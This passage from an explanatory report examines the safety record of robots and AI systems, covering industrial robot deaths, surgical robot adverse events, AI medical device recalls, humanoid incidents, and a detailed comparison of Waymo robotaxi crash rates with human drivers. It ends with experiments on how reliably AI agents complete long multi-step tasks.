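Sources disagree about when a robot first killed a worker in the United States. Layne gives 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant and kept running for 30 minutes before anyone found the body. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) calls a death in Michigan in July 1984 the first documented case, based on the information NIOSH had. The 1984 death was the first that NIOSH investigated, so the two dates are compatible if NIOSH had not yet heard of the earlier death.

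The Michigan case also shows how a safeguard can create a hazard. The company had put up a steel pole to stop the robot's arm from swinging too far. A die-cast operator got past the safety rail while the robot was running, and the back of the robot pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled and kept pressing on his chest, which stopped his heart. He had finished a week of robot training about a month earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going inside the rail. Nobody at the plant seems to have noticed that the robot could trap someone against the pole.

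When NIOSH opened a robotics research centre in 2017, it announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). That is 20 more than Layne found in the same census, even though Layne's count covered two more years. The most likely explanation is that Layne's case-by-case check removed deaths in which no robot took part, and that the two counts defined "robot" differently. Layne notes that the word has no clear definition. Layne's number is better documented, but Layne thinks it is probably too low, because the search would miss any account that used a word such as "manipulator" instead.

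### Deaths per robot-year

Layne found nine deaths in the five years from 2013 to 2017. This report measures exposure by the US stock of industrial robots, using estimates reprinted in the Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*. That source gives US figures from 2015 onward and the growth rate for 2015, which implies the figure for 2014. The figure for 2013 below assumes that the stock grew at the same rate in 2014.

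| Year | Industrial robots in the US at year end |
|---|---|
| 2013 | about 206,000 (extrapolated) |
| 2014 | about 220,000 (from the growth rate) |
| 2015 | 234,245 |
| 2016 | 250,479 |
| 2017 | 262,058 |
| Total | about 1.17 million robot-years |

Nine deaths in 1.17 million robot-years is about 7.7 per million robot-years, or one death a year for every 130,000 robots in use. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is 3.5 to 15 per million.

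The rate also depends on which deaths are counted. NIOSH's earlier count averages about 60% more deaths a year than Layne's. If the same were true of these five years, the rate would be around 12 per million. The stock figures cover only robot arms and similar machines, but the deaths include some caused by mobile robots, so the rate for arms alone would be a little lower. The rate is per robot and doesn't measure the risk to an individual worker, since one maintenance technician may look after fifty robots while most people in the same building never go near one.

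More recent data give a similar result. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists 20 cases under the keyword "Robot" from January 2019 to February 2024. It marks nine as fatal, but one of those workers died of natural causes. The US had about 293,200 robots in 2019 (International Federation of Robotics, 2020) and 393,700 in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025). The other eight deaths, over roughly 1.7 million robot-years, give a rate of about five per million robot-years. This is probably too low because a keyword list can easily miss cases.

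The number of deaths per robot has probably fallen over the decades. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of robots grew enormously. American workplaces had only about 6,200 industrial robots in 1982, according to an estimate CDC cites. The census accounts also became more detailed from 2011, which should have made robot deaths easier to find in the later years.

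Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). At the US rate of deaths per robot, they would kill almost 40 people a year. But guarding and maintenance practices differ between countries, so this is only a rough estimate.

### Injuries that did not kill

Non-fatal injuries are more common, and the recorded number depends heavily on how serious an injury must be to be included. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single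 hand or foot, since a system designed to detect a whole person may miss a finger.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims at an insurer that covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. That is about 54 a year, compared with about ten a year in the OSHA reports for the whole country. About 85% of the claims were minor, involving only medical costs or at most a week off work, and a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts. But 159 claims were for longer absences in Ohio alone, which suggests that the OSHA reports capture only a small part of the harm.

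Yearly Ohio claims fell by 51% over the two decades. This fits with the falling death rate per robot, but changes in how often workers file claims could also explain the drop in claims.

Three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved arms in what the researchers call collaborative applications, where people share the robot's workspace. This category includes welding and material handling, so it may well include many conventional arms, and we do not know how many hours people spent near each type. The claims therefore do not show that robots designed to work beside people are more dangerous. The deaths in Layne's study appear to involve mostly traditional industrial robots, which tend to be heavier and faster. Robots in shared workspaces could cause more injuries but fewer deaths, because contact is frequent but weaker.

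### Robots in surgery

Surgeons operate the surgical robots that hospitals adopted from 2000 onwards by moving hand controls at a console. The robot copies these movements with small instruments inside the patient and doesn't choose what to do. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the reports about these robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2013. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, was a co-author.

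A study of surgical robots found 10,624 reports of adverse events, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of device malfunctions. The malfunctions were mostly mechanical or electrical. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients, electricity arced from the instruments to tissue, and instruments sometimes moved when the surgeon did not intend them to. In about a tenth of all events, the team had to restart the robot, switch to another surgical technique or reschedule the operation.

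Surgeons performed about 1.7 million robotic procedures in the United States between 2007 and 2013. The researchers found about 83 reported deaths and injuries per 100,000 procedures over those years, with no clear rise or fall. Dividing all 144 deaths by the 1.7 million procedures gives roughly 8 deaths per 100,000. This is slightly too high because the deaths include those from 2000 to 2006, before the procedure count begins.

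These figures don't measure the risk that a robot will kill a patient. Manufacturers and hospitals must report a death if a device may have contributed to it, and the FDA warns that a report does not prove that it did. A patient may bleed to death because an instrument failed, because the surgeon cut an artery, or because the tumour had grown into one, and many reports contain too little detail to show which happened. Some complications would also have happened without a robot, so a fair estimate needs a comparison with similar patients who had conventional surgery. Hospitals also fail to report many events, and nobody knows whether this undercount is larger than the overcount from events the robots didn't cause.

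### AI-enabled medical devices

Newer medical devices use machine learning to interpret scans, monitor heart rhythms or guide instruments. Most advise a doctor, so a fatal failure usually requires the doctor to act on the software's mistake. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon revealed. Many recalled devices had faults but never hurt anyone.

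*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) examines reports of actual harm. Its main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From then until late 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place.

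The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI was the cause. The second period was longer, surgeons may have used the system more, and lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to file reports. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a link between the AI and the injuries. To test for a link, researchers would need the number of operations before and after the change and the recorded instrument positions from the operations that went wrong.

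### Humanoid robots in public

Humanoid robots have begun to appear at shows, schools and shopping streets, where they are often uncaged and the people nearby are untrained. The incidents reported in 2026 were minor. In Macau in March, a woman needed hospital treatment after she was frightened to notice a humanoid behind her, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. The robot did not touch her, and a man was operating it as a test.

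In Xinjiang, in western China, a Unitree G1 humanoid in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach during a show. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reported in June that the child was not seriously hurt. The previous month, another robot had tripped during a school performance in the same region and kicked at the performers around it.

NDTV does not establish whether anyone was controlling either robot, and CBS News notes that most of the impressive displays by humanoid robots are pre-programmed or remotely operated. A robot playing back a recorded kick can injure a child who stands too close, even if it uses no learned model. These incidents are therefore better evidence about crowd control than about the reliability of AI. Researchers have measured that reliability more directly in laboratory tests of robots run by language models.

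The usual emergency stop cuts a robot's power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Most older robots don't have this problem. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a working draft in 2025. Because it is written for industry, it would not by itself settle the rules for a robot dancing in front of schoolchildren. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research was slow to adopt the main safety standards. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

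### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

Sales figures suggest that people will encounter many more robots outside cages. The International Federation of Robotics reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Of these, 117,000 were transport and logistics robots. With more robots in use, incidents will probably become more common even if each robot is as safe as before. If the death rate from US industrial robots had stayed at 7.7 per million robot-years, the expected number of deaths would have risen from 1.8 in 2015 to 3.0 in 2024.

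Databases of AI incidents make this harder to see because most collect news stories. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compare tracking AI incidents to tracking a disease when only some patients get tested. The number of known cases depends on how dangerous the disease is, how many people are exposed and how many cases doctors report. The researchers studied autonomous vehicles to see how much this matters, because companies testing them in California must report every collision and the miles they drive.

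They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media coverage. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.20 at most. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that human drivers were supervising. But several shifts in the collision reports also did not appear in the database.

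The researchers then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents stayed about flat, while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that the incidents are explained by growing use rather than growing danger. The evidence for this is weak, because if the true rate were constant, a decline at least as large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). The data give no sign that the vehicles became more dangerous per mile, though they don't establish that the vehicles became safer.

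News coverage probably also misleads people about which other robots are most dangerous. A video of a humanoid kicking a child can attract worldwide attention, while a technician crushed during routine maintenance may get only a line in a regulator's list.

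## The safety record of driverless cars

Data on how much driverless taxis are used is better than for any other machine that AI controls in public. Since 2021, US companies have had to report their automated vehicles' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars travel without a driver. Researchers can therefore work out how often Waymo's cars crash per mile and compare that rate with human drivers' rate, although a fair comparison takes some care.

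### Building a human benchmark

The human benchmark is the rate at which people crash in similar driving. Waymo calculates it from police records and mileage data for the counties where its taxis run, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Dense districts within a county tend to have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each area by its share of the taxis' mileage. It can't yet adjust for time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are yearly averages.

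People also leave many crashes unreported, including an estimated 32% of injury crashes, according to NHTSA. To correct for this, Waymo in effect divides the recorded human rate of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. Robotaxi companies have had to report far smaller incidents. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing raw counts would make the taxis look much worse than human drivers, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It doesn't adjust the human benchmarks for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons are slightly unfair to Waymo if drivers leave some of those crashes unreported too.

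Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records every crash that involves one of its own cars, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as a benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

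Waymo counts every crash in which its car makes contact with something, whoever was at fault. This avoids arguments about blame and catches some faults that a legal ruling might miss. For example, if a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the law may well blame the driver behind. But the count leaves out crashes that a car causes without being touched, because police data do not list such vehicles either. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, but no vehicle hit the Waymo.

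Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. In a study of 25 million driverless miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. But the reduction was still 90% when the Swiss Re study compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer braking systems explain little of the difference.

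### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase. There were 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

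The company has since updated its figures several times. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles through the end of March. By the end of June, the total had reached 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, over which Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

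The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more of these crashes than its cars did, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. Chance has a big effect on a count as small as three, so the true reduction, though large, could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, instead removed the minor crashes from the robotaxi reports and left the police records of human drivers' crashes unchanged (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

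The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, since an ordinary car doesn't have any. Including the doubtful ones, 159 crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

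Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

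The judgements were subjective, but one check suggests they were sensible. The federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered worth reporting, and in only 16% of those they rejected.

### Why the figures differ

Most of the gap between 68% and Waymo's 82% arises because the 68% includes crashes that only damaged property. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's own figure, although the methods differ. Waymo raises the human rate and counts every alleged injury in its own cars' crashes, which gives its cars 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues leave out minor injuries and get 0.28.

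San Francisco is harder to explain. The two sources' benchmarks for human drivers are far apart there.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | Waymo's benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's human benchmark is higher than Teoh and colleagues' by about as much as Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would predict. In San Francisco, it is about 3.6 times what the correction would predict. Most of this gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most. If we apply only the correction for unreported crashes to Teoh and colleagues' figure, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 64% lower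 than the human rate instead of 90% lower, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on how the benchmark weights each neighbourhood.

The 35% figure also relies on San Francisco police records, which seem to omit many crashes that caused only damage. About 53% of the human crashes in those records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo (2025) reports that California's police data undercount damage-only crashes. These omissions make human drivers look safer than they are. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, but that is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

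The reduction in injuries may be partly because the taxis are often empty. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Empty seats can't explain why fewer airbags went off in either vehicle.

Both sets of results depend on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily, so the IIHS study independently checks the crash counts but not the miles. Both also compare Waymo with actual drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but the crash rate for such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

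### Who causes the crashes

Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in five more. Understanding AI reviewed 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24, someone ran into it from a different direction. Nobody touched the Waymo in two others, including the one on the freeway, and fault was mixed or unclear in the last four. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports and may well favor the company, but the car's many cameras would make it hard to misreport who hit whom.

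Where the taxis did contribute, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car braked and stopped on his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it. In San Francisco in 2023, a car from Waymo's former competitor Cruise made the opposite mistake and moved when it should have stayed still. Another vehicle had thrown a woman into its path, and after stopping, the Cruise car pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A rule against moving after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have kept the Waymo on the teenager's foot.

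### Deaths

Waymo's cars had been in three fatal crashes by the end of August 2026, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's review of the records. Those records do not establish that a Waymo car's behaviour caused any of the deaths.

The first crash was in San Francisco in January 2025 and involved several vehicles. A copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. In a statement in Highways News' *San Francisco*, the company blames another car travelling at extreme speed.

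In Tempe that September, a Waymo had slowed to 8 mph to turn into a parking lot and was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the rider and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). That driver's conduct doesn't explain the first impact, and the Waymo may have surprised the rider by slowing.

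The third death was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Police believe that an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road, and that he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo said that its car had detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Police were still investigating when CBS News reported this.

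Federal reports covering most of this period show no other deaths in crashes of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found none for any company between July 2021 and December 2024, and Reyes found only the Tempe death between June 2025 and July 2026. This count excludes the woman whom Uber's test car killed in 2018, because an operator was behind the wheel.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 times per million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars had been involved in two by that point. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. This rough comparison suggests fewer deaths but does not prove it, and Waymo says it needs more miles before it can test deaths separately.

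Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation includes only crashes that people caused, so it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

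### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other company publishes enough to allow a comparison like Waymo's.

| Operator | Driverless miles | What the public can see about crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million to June 2026 | Federal reports with descriptions, and the company's own data files |
| Tesla | About 3.3 million to October 2026 | Federal reports with most details removed |
| Zoox | Not published | Federal reports with descriptions |
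| Apollo Go (China) | Over 118 million by February 2026 | No official crash data |

Tesla has two kinds of automated driving on the road, which makes its record easy to misread. Its robotaxis run without a human driver in several cities, but most Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" belong to private owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) describes a crash in which a car traveling at about 70 mph hit a man crossing the freeway. The 26-year-old man at the wheel told police that the system was driving. This death belongs in the record of supervised driving, as do the 65 deaths that public reports had linked to Tesla's older Autopilot system by October 2025. These deaths can't be compared with Waymo's because a person shared control in every case, many of the miles were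 on freeways, and a driver's inattention may have contributed as much as the software.

Understanding AI found two injury crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. But Tesla removes the crash descriptions from its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can't tell what role the car played. It does the same for crashes that happen under supervised driving. After a fatal collision in Illinois in March 2026, it also withheld the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating domain, according to Dagens PS's *Ny dödskrasch*. Tesla's driverless mileage is too small to show much about deaths. Over 3.3 million miles, human drivers at the IIHS rate would have about a 7% chance of a fatal crash.

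Zoox, owned by Amazon, reported five crashes with injuries over the same months, and a smaller company, May Mobility, reported two. Some of these cars had a safety driver. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Without mileage, these counts cannot show whether either company is safer or more dangerous than Waymo.

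The largest gap in the safety record is in China. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, has driven well over a third as far as Waymo, but the Chinese government does not release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts by the public about robotaxi crashes. The three deaths above are therefore a count for the United States, and the worldwide number of deaths involving driverless cars is unknown.

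### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Driverless cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. Such shared mistakes have already happened several times, without much effect on the crash statistics.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past buses displaying these signals. The company recalled its software in December 2025 by sending its cars an update, but they passed more buses afterwards, and the NTSB opened an inquiry in Austin, according to The Verge Today (2026).

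One case after the recall shows why the fix may have fallen short. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and then requested advice from a remote worker. Waymo's remote staff do not steer the cars but can give them information about a confusing scene. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* reports from the NTSB's account that the worker gave the wrong information and the car drove past the bus. The mistake was no longer only in the software, because the car followed the advice of a worker who was supposed to be a safeguard over its own correct decision to stop.

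Waymo's crash and injury rates don't include the incidents in which its taxis passed school buses without hitting anyone, even though these were clear warnings. The rates also leave out delays to emergency services. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, the death will not appear in any crash database.

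In 2026 Waymo also recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, nearly its entire fleet, because they could drive onto flooded roads. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that several Waymo taxis had done so. Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that July because they could fail to recognise smoke, and one had driven into the scene of an emergency.

The largest known correlated failure of robotaxis happened in Wuhan, China, in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's service appeared to shut down without warning. At least 100 robotaxis stopped where they were, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A driverless car that cannot continue usually stops, and this is often the safest response, but it is much less safe when many cars stop at once on fast roads.

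A low average crash rate doesn't rule out such a fault, because it covers only the conditions the cars have met so far. A fault that appears only in deep water adds nothing to the rate during months of dry weather. When a storm reaches a city, however, every taxi there may meet deep water within an hour, and the rate would then rise very quickly.

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At the IIHS rate, human drivers covering that distance would have roughly five fatal crashes a year. If a faulty update caused a fatal crash in 1% of a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars in one morning, there would be 40 fatal crashes, more than eight years' worth at the human rate. Nothing like this has happened, and companies can reduce the risk by sending updates to a few cars first. But even a perfect safety record up to the day before would be little evidence that such a failure wouldn't happen.

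Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo can install a working repair in every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. The risk therefore depends on how quickly the company notices a fault and whether its first repair works, which the school bus recall gives reason to doubt.

### Where the record applies

All the rates above come from the roads and conditions in which Waymo operated during the period studied. The cars drove on city streets that the company had mapped in advance, in places with hardly any snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo has since begun to carry passengers on freeways, but it has driven too few miles there for a comparison and leaves them out of its results. A low injury rate at 25 mph is weak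 evidence of how safe the cars will be at 65 mph, where a car needs far more room to stop and a stationary taxi is a much greater danger.

Driverless cars can also create risks when they reach the edge of their operating domain. The Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge stopped in traffic because a routing error had taken it onto a road it was not qualified to use. In Miami in March 2026, according to a passenger, another Waymo reached the boundary of its service area because of roadworks, braked abruptly across a freeway ramp, and stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. The human benchmark includes no equivalent mistake because human drivers have no such boundary.

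Waymo also changes its software and hardware as it expands, but it combines the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Its mileage has grown so fast that most of it is recent, which limits the influence of older versions. The results have also stayed similar as the company added cities. In Atlanta, which Waymo first included in its data in June 2026, the cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 5.4 million miles. This is evidence that the safety record can carry over to a new American city with similar weather. It does not show how safe Waymo's cars would be in a Boston snowstorm or with future software, or how safe other companies' cars are.

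## Experiments on the reliability of AI agents and AI-controlled robots

Robots that use AI to cook, clean or fetch tools have a much shorter record of real-world use than Waymo's cars, whose figures cover hundreds of millions of miles. Most of the evidence about these robots comes from experiments in which researchers give a model many tasks and count its errors. Many of these experiments test agents, which are programs that use a language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) to carry out a task by choosing actions, such as searching the web or changing a database. The same kind of model can choose a robot's actions.

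### From one step to a hundred

Most experiments report an average success rate, which is weak evidence about rare failures. A test of a few hundred tasks can show that an agent fails 1% of the time, but it will almost certainly miss a fault that kills someone once in a million tasks. A misspelt file name also lowers the average as much as a deleted database does, if each makes one task fail.

A high success rate on single steps can also be misleading about longer tasks. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To complete such a task 99% of the time, it would need to get about 9,999 of every 10,000 steps right.

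According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), if each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a system will finish with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% per step, the system has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9% an even chance of finishing 693. A small increase in the success rate per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

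The result changes if errors are not independent. If all the errors fall in 1% of the tasks, where every step goes wrong, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but the system finishes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. Real agents show some clustering of this kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of tests in which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran agents several times on the same tasks. In 83% of these sets of runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Clustering is a safety problem because a second attempt, or a backup running the same model, will often fail on the same task.

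Catching and repairing errors can help even more. If a checker caught and repaired nine errors in ten, the system with 99% reliability per step would finish 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that made more than a million moves in a 20-disk puzzle without a mistake by sampling several answers for each move and choosing one by vote. A robot could also use this method before it moves, if it has time, but voting corrects only errors that differ between samples. If the camera image doesn't show a child behind a door, every sample will lack that information.

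Without such checks, one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more errors later. Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

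*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on following a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with sixteen. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, 87% at eight links would have meant 76% at sixteen. Current models are much more capable, so the 13% does not apply to them, but the experiment shows that a short test can greatly overestimate performance on a longer task.

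Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for models to succeed on 80% of them rather than 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task could reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 50 seconds, and 99.9% only on tasks that take about five seconds. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives an even shorter length, between about 10 and 36 seconds, though METR had too little data to measure success rates that high.

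Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curve can't show whether this is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Extrapolating from a 50% success rate to the rate a dangerous machine needs is therefore very uncertain.

### Accuracy and reliability

The most detailed study of agent reliability is by Rabanser and colleagues, whose safety score the first section described. They used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and calculate. In the second, τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask an agent to change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the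 rest contained errors.

The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random. They used the results to score four aspects of reliability. Consistency is how similar the repeated runs are, and robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

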